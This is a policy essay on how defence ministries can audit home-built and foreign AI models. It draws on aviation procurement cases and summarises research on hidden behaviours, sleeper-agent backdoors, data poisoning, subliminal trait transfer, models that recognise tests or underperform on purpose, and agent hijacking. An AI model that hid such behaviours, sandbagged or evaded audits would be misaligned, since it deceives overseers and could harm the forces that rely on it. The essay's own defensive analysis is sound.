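A drone that cannot detect other aircraft is dangerous near airliners, even if its paperwork is complete. Engineers could fix this by fitting the missing equipment. The 120 components without documents may all have been sound, but confirming this required evidence from the manufacturer or expensive new tests.

People easily confuse a lack of evidence with a fault. In 2004 the National Audit Office found "insufficient evidence" that the Chinook software met British standards. Four years later, its press notice for *Chinook Mk3 Helicopters* stated that the software had not met them. Both can be true if a standard demands proof, but a reader of the press notice would assume that somebody had found a fault, when the cockpit may have been safe all along.

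Grounding an aircraft that may be safe is also dangerous. MPs found that the shortage of helicopters had forced British troops in Afghanistan to make more dangerous journeys by road. For special operations, crews flew older Chinooks with an added night-flying kit that made the aircraft harder to fly and was a serious safety risk.

With AI, ministries are more likely to make the opposite mistake. An aircraft needs a permit to fly, so it stays on the ground if the evidence is missing. A headquarters rarely needs an equivalent permit to start using a model, so the model may stay in use without the evidence, with no grounded aircraft to draw attention to the problem.

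### Answers only

With the lowest level of access, a ministry can only send a model inputs and read its answers. This is enough to measure how often the model mistakes a lorry for a tank, and to test whether smoke or a reworded question changes the result. Most evidence about ordinary performance comes from such tests, which a buyer can run without learning any of the developer's secrets.

A model's answers are less helpful for finding behaviour that somebody has hidden. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open-weight language model to have hidden behaviours and not to admit to them. The 14 behaviours included flattering the user and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The researchers repeated the test 16 times per model with each set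 of tools, and counted a run as a success if any of the ten guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs.

The agent's success rate varied widely around the average, depending on the behaviour. In 60 of 64 runs, it identified models that withheld information to protect animals, but it identified models that agreed with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. A tester can see some behaviours in almost any conversation but will see others only by happening to raise the right subject.

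A real tester would also do worse than these figures suggest, because nobody would tell them which guesses were right. A ministry that ran the agent 16 times would have 160 guesses, most of them wrong. A list that contains the right answer is still useful, because testing a suspicion is much easier than thinking of it. All 56 models had something to find, so the success rates do not measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

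Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour a particular politician, but only in narrow circumstances. In those circumstances the main models showed the behaviour about 70 per cent of the time. Testers using five questioning techniques, each with 30 responses per model, never found it unless they already knew which politician to ask about. Knowing only the circumstances that triggered it did not help. Even when they knew the name, no technique revealed the behaviour in more than 17 per cent of any model's responses. An automated auditing program could not reliably tell the altered models from untouched ones unless it was given both the name and the circumstances, and even then its scores were inconsistent.

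These results are worse than a ministry would want, but they come from language models. A model that only labels vehicles in photographs cannot discuss politicians, and its hidden behaviour would probably be simpler, such as ignoring any vehicle with a certain mark on its roof. Testers could not find that behaviour by asking it questions and would have to test it on a photograph of a vehicle with that mark.

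### Intermediate outputs

Some developers also let customers see what a model produces before its final answer, such as the probability an image model assigns to each possible label. A ministry can use those probabilities to check whether the model's wrong answers tend to have lower probabilities than its right ones, and to decide which cases a person should review. If the model assigns a probability of 99 per cent to its wrong answers, reviewing only the low-probability cases will not catch them.

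A language model may write out its reasoning before it answers, though some services show customers only a summary. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested how much this reasoning helps an auditor. The researchers trained models to show race, gender or age biases in clinical questions, and asked an auditing agent to find each bias. It found racial biases most often and age biases least often. The researchers also measured how often each model openly used its bias in its written reasoning when it gave a biased answer. This rate correlated closely with the agent's success when it had no access to the model's internals (0.79, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

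Reading a model's reasoning is worthwhile, but it works best on models that write down their real reasons. A ministry should not treat reasoning that shows no problems as proof that there are none, because a model can act on a bias it never mentions.

### Weights

A tester who has the model's weights can run as many trials as the computers allow, without telling the developer what the tests contain. The tester can also calculate which small changes to an image would most affect the model's answer. An enemy would want to make the same calculation to design camouflage that fools the model, and a ministry that makes it first can look for a remedy. A tester who sees only the model's answers needs a great deal of trial and error to find such changes.

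With the weights, researchers can also study the numbers inside a model as it works. Results from these *white-box* methods have been modest so far, although the methods may sound equivalent to reading a helicopter's source code. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models. On models trained more thoroughly not to confess, the tools lowered it by almost four percentage points on average. Their output was often noisy, and it led the agent to follow false leads.

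The best tools worked through text. With one, which made the model continue a passage as if completing a document, the agent succeeded in 58 per cent of runs. Another made the model write the user's side of the conversation. Some of the altered models gave only praise to researchers from one company and treated everyone else normally, which the agent rarely noticed in ordinary conversation. When the second tool made these models invent a user, they produced people who said they worked for that company. In one group of models, the agent then found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs. Testers might use a similar method to check whether a model behaves differently for one country's army.

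Researchers call these text methods *black-box* because they do not involve examining the model's internals. A remote service may still block them by accepting only normal conversations, while anyone who has the weights can use them. At present, this freedom to test in unusual ways may be more useful to a ministry than the ability to examine the internals.

Even the best tools raised the success rate by no more than about two points on the hardest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from example conversations and had the more thorough training against confessing. A ministry would not know which group its own model resembled. However, the investigating agent in these experiments ran on a small commercial model from 2025, and a stronger agent might do better.

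### Training data and records

Testers who have the training data can search it for the cause of a behaviour instead of trying to provoke the behaviour. Lamerton and Roger gave another AI model 100 random conversations from their training data and asked it to rate how worrying each one was. It picked out harmful examples even when they made up about 3 per cent of the data, although it became less accurate as the share fell.

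If 3 per cent of the examples are harmful, a random sample of 100 has about a one in twenty chance of containing none of them. If one in 10,000 were harmful, the sample would miss them 99 times in 100. A ministry should therefore screen all of the data if it can, which is a large job for a language model's training data but manageable for a few hundred thousand labelled photographs.

A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues also supports wide access. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that four teams tried to find a hidden objective in a language model. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Four teams are too few to prove that access made the difference, but the result is what one would expect.

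Data and records also help with more ordinary faults. If testers learn that the training set contained almost no photographs taken in snow, they know to test the model on snow scenes first. They can also check whether the developer tested the model on images already used to train it. But they need some assurance that the model was really trained on this data, because a developer with something to hide could supply a cleaned-up copy. Logs and digital fingerprints of the files make that deception harder, but they have to be made during training.

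### What a clean test run proves

Whatever the level of access, ministries will probably rely mostly on counting failures. If *n* independent trials produce no failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate *p* comes from setting the chance of such a clean run to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

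*p* ≈ 3/*n*

In testing, 3,000 trials without a failure support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, while 30 support only a claim of fewer than 1 in 10.

The trials have to be independent, and test images often are not. If 3,000 pictures come from 30 drone flights, with 100 nearly identical frames from each, they may provide little more evidence than 30 trials would. A supplier can then honestly report 3,000 successes, even though they support an upper limit on the failure rate closer to 1 in 10 than 1 in 1,000.

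The rule also applies only to situations like those in the trials, so it reveals little about a hidden trigger. If the trigger appeared by chance in one test image in a million, testers would have a 0.3 per cent chance of meeting it in 3,000 trials, and they would need about three million trials for a 95 per cent chance. An enemy who knows the trigger could make the model fail every time, even if it fails less than once in 1,000 ordinary cases.

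A similar problem arises when a language model recognises a test from clues, such as an invented place name or an unusually tidy scenario, and may behave differently as a result. More trials with the same clues only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves during tests. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which testers without access to the models' internals could not identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

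A ministry can reduce this risk by giving the model test cases mixed with real material from exercises, while people do the actual work without seeing its answers. This makes the tests harder to recognise, but it won't reveal a trigger that the enemy is saving for a war.

### Where the four routes stand

| Route | Intermediate outputs | Weights | Training data and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-trained | If the contract provides for them | If the contract provides for them | If the contract provides for them and the developer kept them |
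| Home-adapted | Yes for the original model | Yes for the original; for the adapted version, if the contract provides for them | Often available for the fine-tuning, rarely for the original training |
| Foreign closed model, hosted at home | On the developer's terms | Usually not, even if the model runs on the ministry's computers | Rarely |
| Foreign model as a remote service | On the developer's terms | No | Rarely |

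All four routes let the buyer see the model's answers. But with a remote service, the supplier receives the test cases, which may show what the ministry is worried about. The supplier can also change the model between the test and the first day of use, and the ministry may not be able to tell.

A home-trained model offers the widest possible access, because a domestic developer can hand over everything from the first training file to the final weights. But access to a foreign open-weight model is more certain, because its weights are already public. The ministry can also compare the original with a domestic firm's adapted version. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research by Julian Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared the internal activity of models before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could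 only question the models. This comparison can help show what the domestic firm added, but not what was already in the foreign original.

### Does building at home guarantee access?

One clear advantage of home production is that foreign export controls are less likely to stop the buyer from inspecting the code. After the Chinook affair, the British government promised not to sign contracts until it had arranged access to essential source code or found another way to show that the system was safe. It added in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2009) that, when buying abroad, it would bear in mind the further restrictions that foreign export authorities might impose. An American company that is willing to show its code to British inspectors may still need the US government's permission, while a British company that owns all of its code does not.

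A defence ministry has no automatic legal right to a firm's secrets just because the firm is in the same country. A model's weights may be a young company's most valuable property, and the company may want to sell the same model to banks and foreign armies. It has good reason to worry about leaks, since anyone who copies the weights file has the whole product. The company may also hold training data under licences that forbid sharing.

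The same question arose over the German-developed sensor system in Euro Hawk. In *Konsequenzen aus dem Rüstungsprojekt „Euro Hawk“*, the Green MPs Keul, Brugger and colleagues (2014) asked the government whether the system's file of evidence was complete, and whether future contracts would oblige suppliers to produce the documents needed for certification and pay for any extra tests. They would not have needed to ask about the sensor if buying from a domestic supplier guaranteed access to the evidence.

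The contract therefore has to state what the ministry will receive. For a model, the most important items are a working copy of the exact version the forces will use and the right to test it without the developer present. The ministry also needs permission to show the model to independent testers, its auditors and perhaps allied evaluators, because a clause like Northrop Grumman's could exclude all of them. The contract should also settle who keeps the weights and records if the company goes bankrupt or a foreign firm buys it. Holding back part of the price until testers have loaded and run the model would give the developer a reason to deliver a usable copy.

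The best time to get these terms is while several companies are competing. The British government said in 2009 that it would count a refusal of access against a bidder. That threat has little force if the government has already promised to buy from the country's only model developer. A ministry that insists on a home-trained model may then get worse terms than it could have had from a foreign company eager for a large order, or by using an open-weight model, which nobody can withhold.

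Developers and ministries can compromise over the risk of leaks. Testers could work with the weights in a secure government building, on computers with no outside connection, and return or destroy the copy afterwards. Testing on the developer's premises would protect the weights better but would make the ministry's secret test cases harder to protect. The ministry would have to decide which leak would do more harm.

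### Weights without specialists

A small country may win full access but have nobody who can use it. The Chinook auditors rightly warned that having source code does not guarantee an answer, and model weights are much harder to interpret than source code.

Even so, ordinary software engineers can use the file without understanding what its billions of numbers mean. They can run the ministry's own test images, keep a fingerprint of the version that passed, and check that computers in the field have the same version. When the developer delivers an update, they can run the old and new versions side by side. If Britain had held the Chinook code but had no software analysts, it would have gained much less, because engineers could not have tested the code by flying the helicopters through cloud 3,000 times.

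Searching for hidden behaviour is harder and requires judgement even with tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often had the right evidence and still missed the answer. It never used the basic version of the text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs where that tool was available. In another case, a white-box tool showed unusual activity related to programming competitions in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests. Instead of pursuing this, the agent asked general questions about puzzles, a mistake an inexperienced official could easily make.

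If the contract allows it, a ministry without specialists could give a copy of the model to a university, a private testing company or an ally. It could also use an AI agent, as these researchers did, which is far cheaper than hiring a team. But the agent in *AuditBench* and the models Lamerton and Roger used to screen their data and judge the results all came from the American company Anthropic. A government that wants to keep foreign companies out of its military AI would have to either let a foreign model read its home-built model's answers or run the audit on its own computers with an open-weight model, which may be less capable.

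## Foreign models and data inside home-built AI

Some home-built systems are foreign designs that a government has altered for its own forces. Britain's Watchkeeper, an unarmed surveillance drone, is a version of the Israeli firm Elbit's Hermes 450. The British branch of the French company Thales led the project and built the drones in Leicester with Elbit. The army wanted a radar that could see through cloud, automatic take-off and landing, protection against ice, and permission to fly in British airspace.

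The Aviationist's *Watchkeeper Withdrawal Now Scheduled for March 2027* (2025) recounts that the Hermes 450 had been in service since 1998, but its British version, Watchkeeper, took years to become usable. Britain ordered 54 in 2007, and the military aviation regulator certified the drone only in 2014. By 2018 the programme was £200 million over budget and five drones had crashed. When the government announced in November 2024 that it would scrap the fleet, the defence publisher Janes counted seven acknowledged losses and only 11 aircraft in use. The government later decided to keep Watchkeeper for two more years, until March 2027. Army Technology reports that this will cost over £95 million.

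While it waited for Watchkeeper, the army leased nine of the original drones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Watchkeepers* (2015) put the cost at £206 million over seven years, or about £3.3 million per drone per year. British forces lost several of these too. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Watchkeeper, because the leased drones flew mostly in the dry air of Iraq and Afghanistan under wartime rules, while Watchkeeper had to satisfy a peacetime regulator in weather so poor that the army moved some trials to Ascension Island. But the army could hardly use Watchkeeper during the wars in which it needed a drone, and it could use the leased ones.

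In the first crash, in 2014, the automatic landing system registered a touchdown while the drone was still in the air. After a later crash, Lieutenant General Felton, the military's head of safety, wrote that the ministry and Thales had "an incomplete level of detailed technical understanding" of the system. According to Janes, the crash reports recommended more than 50 modifications.

Years of flying the Hermes 450 had shown that its airframe, engine and controls worked together. Watchkeeper's new landing system gave a computer control at the most dangerous moment of the flight, and experience with the Hermes 450 provided no evidence about how that computer would perform. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism described Watchkeeper as designed from scratch, whereas The Aviationist calls it a derivative. "Derivative" may be fair for a part such as the wing, but it would have been safer to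 assess the whole aircraft as a new design.

Britain has chosen the Tekever AR5 to replace it, and the defence ministry called that drone "Proven in Ukraine", as Janes reports. The evidence from Ukraine will apply to the British fleet as long as the army buys the version that flew there and uses it in much the same way.

### How much evidence survives fine-tuning

Engineers could list the parts of the Hermes 450 that Britain had changed, but fine-tuning can shift a model's weights slightly throughout, and nobody can tell from the weights which behaviour has stayed the same. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on an ordinary set of harmless instructions. The share of harmful requests that it answered rose from 0.3 to about 16 per cent. Meta's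 original safety results therefore no longer described the altered model, though newer models may hold up better.

A ministry can measure how much of the old evidence still applies. If it runs the original and the adapted model on the same cases, the adapted model can be wrong only where the original was also wrong or where the two disagree. So

failure rate of the adapted model ≤ failure rate of the original + rate of disagreement

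Suppose earlier tests showed that the original model fails in less than one in 1,000 cases, and that the original and adapted models disagree on 50 of 3,000 new images, or 1.7 per cent. Ignoring sampling error, the ministry can then claim a failure rate below about 1.8 per cent for the adapted model, which is 18 times the limit for the original. The adapted model may do much better than that, since it may be right in most of the 50 cases, and a person can find out by checking only those 50. The method suits models that give short answers, such as the type of a vehicle. Disagreement is harder to define for language models, because two of them can word the same advice differently.

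### Which layers are domestic

An AI system has several layers, and each can come from a different country. *Chips* do the calculations. A *base model* is a general model trained on a great deal of *training data*. Fine-tuning adapts it, and *surrounding software* supplies it with information and passes on its answers.

The base model and its training data usually affect a system's behaviour most. Foreign chips are mainly a risk to supply, although a developer may have to compress a model to fit the chips on a vehicle, which changes the model's weights.

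Governments use the word "sovereign" for many combinations of home-built and foreign layers. According to *Building sovereign defense AI*, by the French company Mistral AI, Singapore's defence laboratory built a custom language model with Mistral's training system. The team behind the US Army's chatbot, CamoGPT, told the Army's *ARMY INTELLIGENCE* that it trains no language models and hosts ones from Meta, Google and Mistral, so the chatbot can run on a French model.

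France has one of the strongest claims to a domestic system. The French Army has been developing Arcadia, a battlefield command system, with Mistral, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus. General Patrick Justel, the army's deputy chief of staff, called it "our response to Maven", the American system that NATO uses (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*). The army took Arcadia to exercises in Romania, France and Poland, but it will not enter service before the end of 2027, according to Lausson (2026), in *Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines*.

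Arcadia includes Berthier, a language model for staff officers. According to a Taiwanese newspaper report, 自由時報's *AI當參謀？* (2026), Berthier combines information from drones, radar and electronic warfare and drafts courses of action, from which a commander chooses. The newspaper calls the model the army's own and names no base model. Mistral is a partner in Arcadia, so one of its models would be a natural base for Berthier, but that is only a guess. The page for *Mistral-Military-24B*, an unrelated, publicly available model specialised in French and NATO doctrine, discloses much more. It describes how the developers trained the model on public military text and merged the result with an existing model. It also restricts the model to research and education.

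In December 2025 the French armed forces ministry notified a separate three-year agreement with Mistral. It covers models, assistants and document processing, including on the ministry's own computers, according to Tech Newsday's *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout* (2026). Army Recognition notes that the contract's value is undisclosed. Its uses were also undisclosed at first, according to TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal*. By October 2026 they included drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running Pendragon, a robotic unit, according to Thierry (2026), in *Un véritable changement de paradigme*. Evidence from contract drafting supports very little about the use in Pendragon, because a bad instruction to a robot may hurt someone rather than give a lawyer extra work.

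| Layer | Berthier | Mistral's agreement | South Korea's national models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Foreign, mostly American |
| Base model | Unclear | French | Korean, trained from new weights |
| Training data | Undisclosed | Largely undisclosed | Partly disclosed |
| Fine-tuning | French | French, details undisclosed | Korean |
| Surrounding software | French and European | Varies with the use | Korean, with some foreign open-source code |

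A report from the École de guerre économique's *Doctrine militaire et transformation des conflits* proposes that France measure the share of components in Arcadia and Pendragon that neither France nor Europe controls. The index would multiply each risk's probability by the square of its severity. Squaring the severity is sensible, because a plain count would treat a foreign cable and a foreign base model as equal. But the index would measure only dependence, so a French component with no test results would still score well.

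France also hopes to sell military AI to countries that want neither American nor Chinese technology, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies. A Polish or Greek ministry that bought Arcadia would be importing it and would have to ask France for the information missing from the table.

### South Korea's argument about "from scratch"

South Korea has gone further than most countries in defining a domestic model. Its science ministry runs a civilian contest to produce national models that reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best. The ministry excludes fine-tuned versions of foreign models. To count as independent, a model must start with its weights set to random numbers, and its developer must train it using its own design, data and methods, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*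 (2026).

Five teams entered the first round, and three were soon accused of using foreign parts. On 1 January 2026 Seok-hyun Ko, the head of a rival start-up, claimed that Solar Open 100B, from the company Upstage, derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. Ko based the claim on a *cosine similarity* of 96.8 per cent between certain parameters of the two models, KoreaTechDesk reports. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and 100 per cent means exactly the same direction.

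The figure sounds damning, but the parameters in question are scaling factors, which tend to be positive numbers of similar size in any model. If two unrelated lists have entries with the same average *m* and standard deviation *s*, their cosine similarity is about

1 / (1 + (*s*/*m*)²)

When the entries vary by 18 per cent around their average, this gives 96.8 per cent without any copying. Upstage responded with a public verification, and Ko apologised (Digital Today). Ko still maintained that the two models had nearly identical structures and that Upstage had used most of GLM's training code without saying so at first (The Asia Business Daily). Upstage conceded only that it had used open-source code in the software that runs the model, and it corrected the credit (Digital Today).

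Naver Cloud acknowledged that its model used the weights of a vision encoder from Qwen, a model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Finejin's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components*. An encoder turns pictures or sound into numbers that a language model can use. The government disqualified Naver, although only the last-placed team was due to be eliminated. Naver's defenders argued that the encoders were separate networks from the language model, according to the newsletter SemiAnalysis.

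For a military user, the government's distinction between code and weights makes sense. Engineers can read and replace borrowed code, and borrowing a model's published general structure brings in little of its behaviour. The Asia Business Daily's *Independent K-Architecture Is Not Easy* points out that none of the five teams presented an entirely independent design. A borrowed encoder is more serious, because if it represents a decoy and a tank the same way, the language model that uses its output can't distinguish them, even if the rest of the system is Korean.

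The contest tests for independence and general ability, and the Qwen encoder may be better than anything Naver could have trained in the time. Its error rate can't be inferred from the disqualification. The rule is more useful as a reason to keep records, because a team that wants to prove it started from random weights has to save its training history, which a defence ministry's testers would want anyway.

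### What a base model passes on

Fine-tuning adjusts a model only as far as the examples require. If a ministry fine-tunes a foreign model on maps and logistics reports, those examples do not correct what the model learned earlier about diplomacy or computer code. Even training aimed at unwanted behaviour can leave some of it in place. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. The behaviour survived the usual methods of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. The experiment does not show that any developer has sold a model like this, because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves.

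Removing known behaviour is easier, though the behaviour may return. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to answer questions the Chinese government censors. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) found that the retrained model answered them, but that some of the refusals returned in a compressed copy, of the kind people use on cheaper chips. A ministry that tested the full model in a data centre and put the compressed one in a vehicle would have tested the wrong model, just as hours flown on the Hermes 450 were the wrong evidence for Watchkeeper's landing system.

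A model can also acquire behaviour from another model's answers. Developers often use a strong model to write training examples for a weaker one, which learns the knowledge in those answers along with any errors and slants. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can also learn things that no reader would find in the examples. They instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, removed everything except the numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the same original model on the lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. In a similar test, a model that gave harmful advice also passed on its harmful tendency through numbers.

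The transfer largely failed when the two models came from different base models. A domestic firm that takes an open-weight model and uses the same model to write its fine-tuning examples therefore creates the conditions in which hidden traits spread. A home-trained model that starts from random weights avoids that effect, even if it learns from a foreign model's answers, though it will still pick up whatever those answers openly contain. South Korea's rule on new weights therefore has a possibly unintended benefit for assurance.

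The same thing can happen within one country. SK Telecom (2025) describes its contest entry, A.X K1, as a "teacher model" for smaller, specialised models. If a defence ministry adopts several of these smaller models, they may share a fault that comparing them will not reveal.

### How little poisoned data is enough

*Poisoned data* are training examples that somebody has planted to change a model's behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues from Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model of any of these sizes produce gibberish when its input contained a hidden trigger, while 100 were not reliably enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest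 model's training text, which was over 20 times as long as the smallest model's. The result contradicts developers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach a model something subtler, such as favouring one country's forces. The largest model tested was also small by current standards. Even so, a random sample of the training text would almost never include documents this rare.

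Adding clean data may not reliably fix poisoning either. It makes the poisoned examples rarer, but clean examples that contrast with them could also teach the model to respond more precisely to a hidden trigger. If a ministry buys a dataset, tests a model trained on it and finds nothing wrong, it should therefore test again after mixing in its own archive.

A ministry can control fine-tuning data more easily than a base model's training data. It can record who took and labelled each photograph, and exclude material handled by unknown people. It cannot do this for a foreign base model. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, warn governments that most "open-source" models have open weights without full disclosure of their training data. Methods for finding hidden triggers in a model without those data are still weak.

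### American tests of Chinese models

Many domestic firms will start from a Chinese model because Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that, by some measures, modified Chinese models on public sites outnumbered those from the main American providers in 2025. The most detailed government tests of Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department.

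CAISI's first large report, in September 2025, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models (NIST, 2025). The report also tested *agents*, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. DeepSeek's agents were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task (Axios, *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025).

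The second result matters more to an army. Soldiers ask for things that a civilian safeguard might block, so a ministry may want a model with fewer refusals. But a headquarters model that reads captured documents or intercepted messages must not obey any instructions the enemy has written in them.

The report also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, one DeepSeek model did so in 5 per cent of English answers and 12 per cent of Chinese ones, while the American models did so in 2 to 3 per cent. An officer asking in English would rarely notice. CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was also heavily censored in Chinese (CAISI). A ministry that wants to know what its system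 has inherited from a foreign model should therefore test it in the original developer's language, even if the ministry's own staff will never use that language.

CAISI, the evaluator, has an interest in these results. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, the work is part of a US plan to assess foreign AI while securing American leadership. The Commerce Department would also like other governments to buy American. The press summaries stress ratios, which make small differences look large. But CAISI has also published findings that do not suit that interest. It judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier (CAISI), and possibly harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested (CAISI). It also cautioned that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get round the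 model's safeguards, which is true of American open-weight models as well.

A second evaluator helps, as when Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI together tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's next large model, in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the report compares the models' abilities, not their safeguards.

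Few comparable tests of American models come from governments with no stake in them. Britain's institute tests them regularly, but with the developers' cooperation and as a close ally. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has the opposite national interest, ran one set of risk tests on American and Chinese models and reported that none crossed its "red lines". University researchers have come closer to a neutral comparison of political slant. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl et al., 2024) asked a range of models to describe several thousand political figures, in English and in Chinese, and then to judge how favourable each description was. The models' opinions differed with the language and with the region of the company that made them. American models have a slant too, and a European ministry inherits it when it fine-tunes one of them.

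A small country that can't afford a large evaluation could run the same few hundred questions on every base model it is considering, including American and domestic ones. Chatham House argues that middle powers are much better off relying on foreign open models than on closed ones, but warns that they remain dependent. An open model also lets a ministry run the questions itself and publish or share the answers without asking the developer.

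### Does training at home avoid the problem?

A developer that trains its own language model does not inherit another model's weights, but it needs far more text than any ministry owns and takes most of it from the public web. That text includes foreign propaganda, answers from foreign models that people have posted, and possibly planted documents. An attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size, so a small national model is no safer than a large one. A country with a less common language may be worse off, because fewer pages cover each subject and a few hundred false ones make up a larger share of them.

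The evidence about deliberate influence is uncertain. Pravda, a Russian network of websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American rating company NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots, including one from the French developer Mistral, repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers. Later that year, in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots with different questions and found that 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation. They thought the chatbots mostly relied on the network when better sources were missing. The tests show that Mistral's chatbot was exposed to the same websites as its American rivals, but not how much the models had absorbed in training, because some answers in both tests came from live web searches.

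A domestic developer that trains its own model can keep a record of every document it used, search the whole collection when somebody discovers a planted one, and retrain without it. Retraining a large model is very expensive, so the developer may prefer to patch it. A domestic firm that fine-tunes a foreign model would usually not learn that the planted document was in the training data. With Switzerland's national model, Apertus, outsiders can search the training data as well, because its makers published the means of reconstructing it.

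Training at home is much more practical for narrow tasks. A model that only labels vehicles needs no text from the web. Developers usually start it from a foreign model that has already learned to recognise everyday objects, since this saves time and images. A ministry with enough labelled photographs of its own can instead start from random weights, at a small fraction of the cost of a language model, and know where every example came from. It can also train a second version from the foreign model and compare the two on the same images. If the second version is much more accurate in snow and smoke, the ministry will have to decide whether avoiding the foreign model is worth the extra mistakes.

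## How much use and safety testing a model has had before purchase

A popular foreign model may also make fewer mistakes because millions of people have already used it and reported problems. Engineers use the term *reliability growth* for the drop in failures as use exposes faults and developers fix them. A new home-built system has few users at first, so its buyer has to discover faults that earlier customers would otherwise have found.

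Common faults appear first. A fault that occurs once in 100 hours on average will almost certainly appear in a fleet's first 1,000 hours of use, while one that occurs once in 10,000 hours has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in that time. Early fixes therefore tend to help more than later ones, as the US National Academies explain in a study of defence testing.

In 1962 J. T. Duane of the American company General Electric studied failures in five kinds of machinery, including aircraft generators and a jet engine. They fitted a simple relation:

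*M* = *K* × *T*ᵅ

Here *M* is the mean time between failures since testing began, *T* is the total operating time, *K* is a constant, and α measures how quickly reliability grows. With α = 0.4, ten times the operating time multiplies *M* by 10 to the power 0.4, or about 2.5, and a hundred times the operating time multiplies it by about 6.3.

The British *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* recommends planning with α = 0.4, but only if the project includes reliability testing and engineers correct faults quickly. Its examples show how much reliability growth depends on that condition. They start with a machine that fails every 60 hours on average in its first 100 hours of testing. The last column gives the average time between failures at the end of the tests, which is *M*/(1 − α) because *M* includes the early failures.

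| Effort to fix faults | α | Hours of testing | Interval between failures at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 0.1 | 10,000 | Just over 100 hours |
| Prompt | 0.4 | 9,000 | 600 hours |
| Vigorous | 0.6 | 1,000 | 600 hours |

A small fleet whose engineers fix every fault quickly can become far more reliable than one with ten times the use and an indifferent manufacturer.

### Australia's Seasprites

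Australia's Super Seasprites, the naval helicopters that cost A$1.4 billion and never became usable, were imports based on a long-established design. The American firm Kaman rebuilt them from former US Navy aircraft, according to FlightGlobal. But Australia ordered only 11, and it wanted a crew of two instead of three, which required a new system to combine the navigation, sensors and weapons. It also wanted a new flight-control computer.

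ANAO's *The Super Seasprite* reports that within two months of the navy starting to fly the helicopters in late 2003, one helicopter's automatic flight controls moved to the end of their range without any command from the pilot, and its nose pitched down. By March 2006 this kind of failure had happened four times in about 1,600 flying hours, not counting failures that testers had caused on purpose. The specification allowed one potentially catastrophic failure in a million hours. The military's engineers could not calculate a credible rate for this failure, so they assumed one in 500 hours, which was 2,000 times the limit. The navy stopped flying the helicopters that month.

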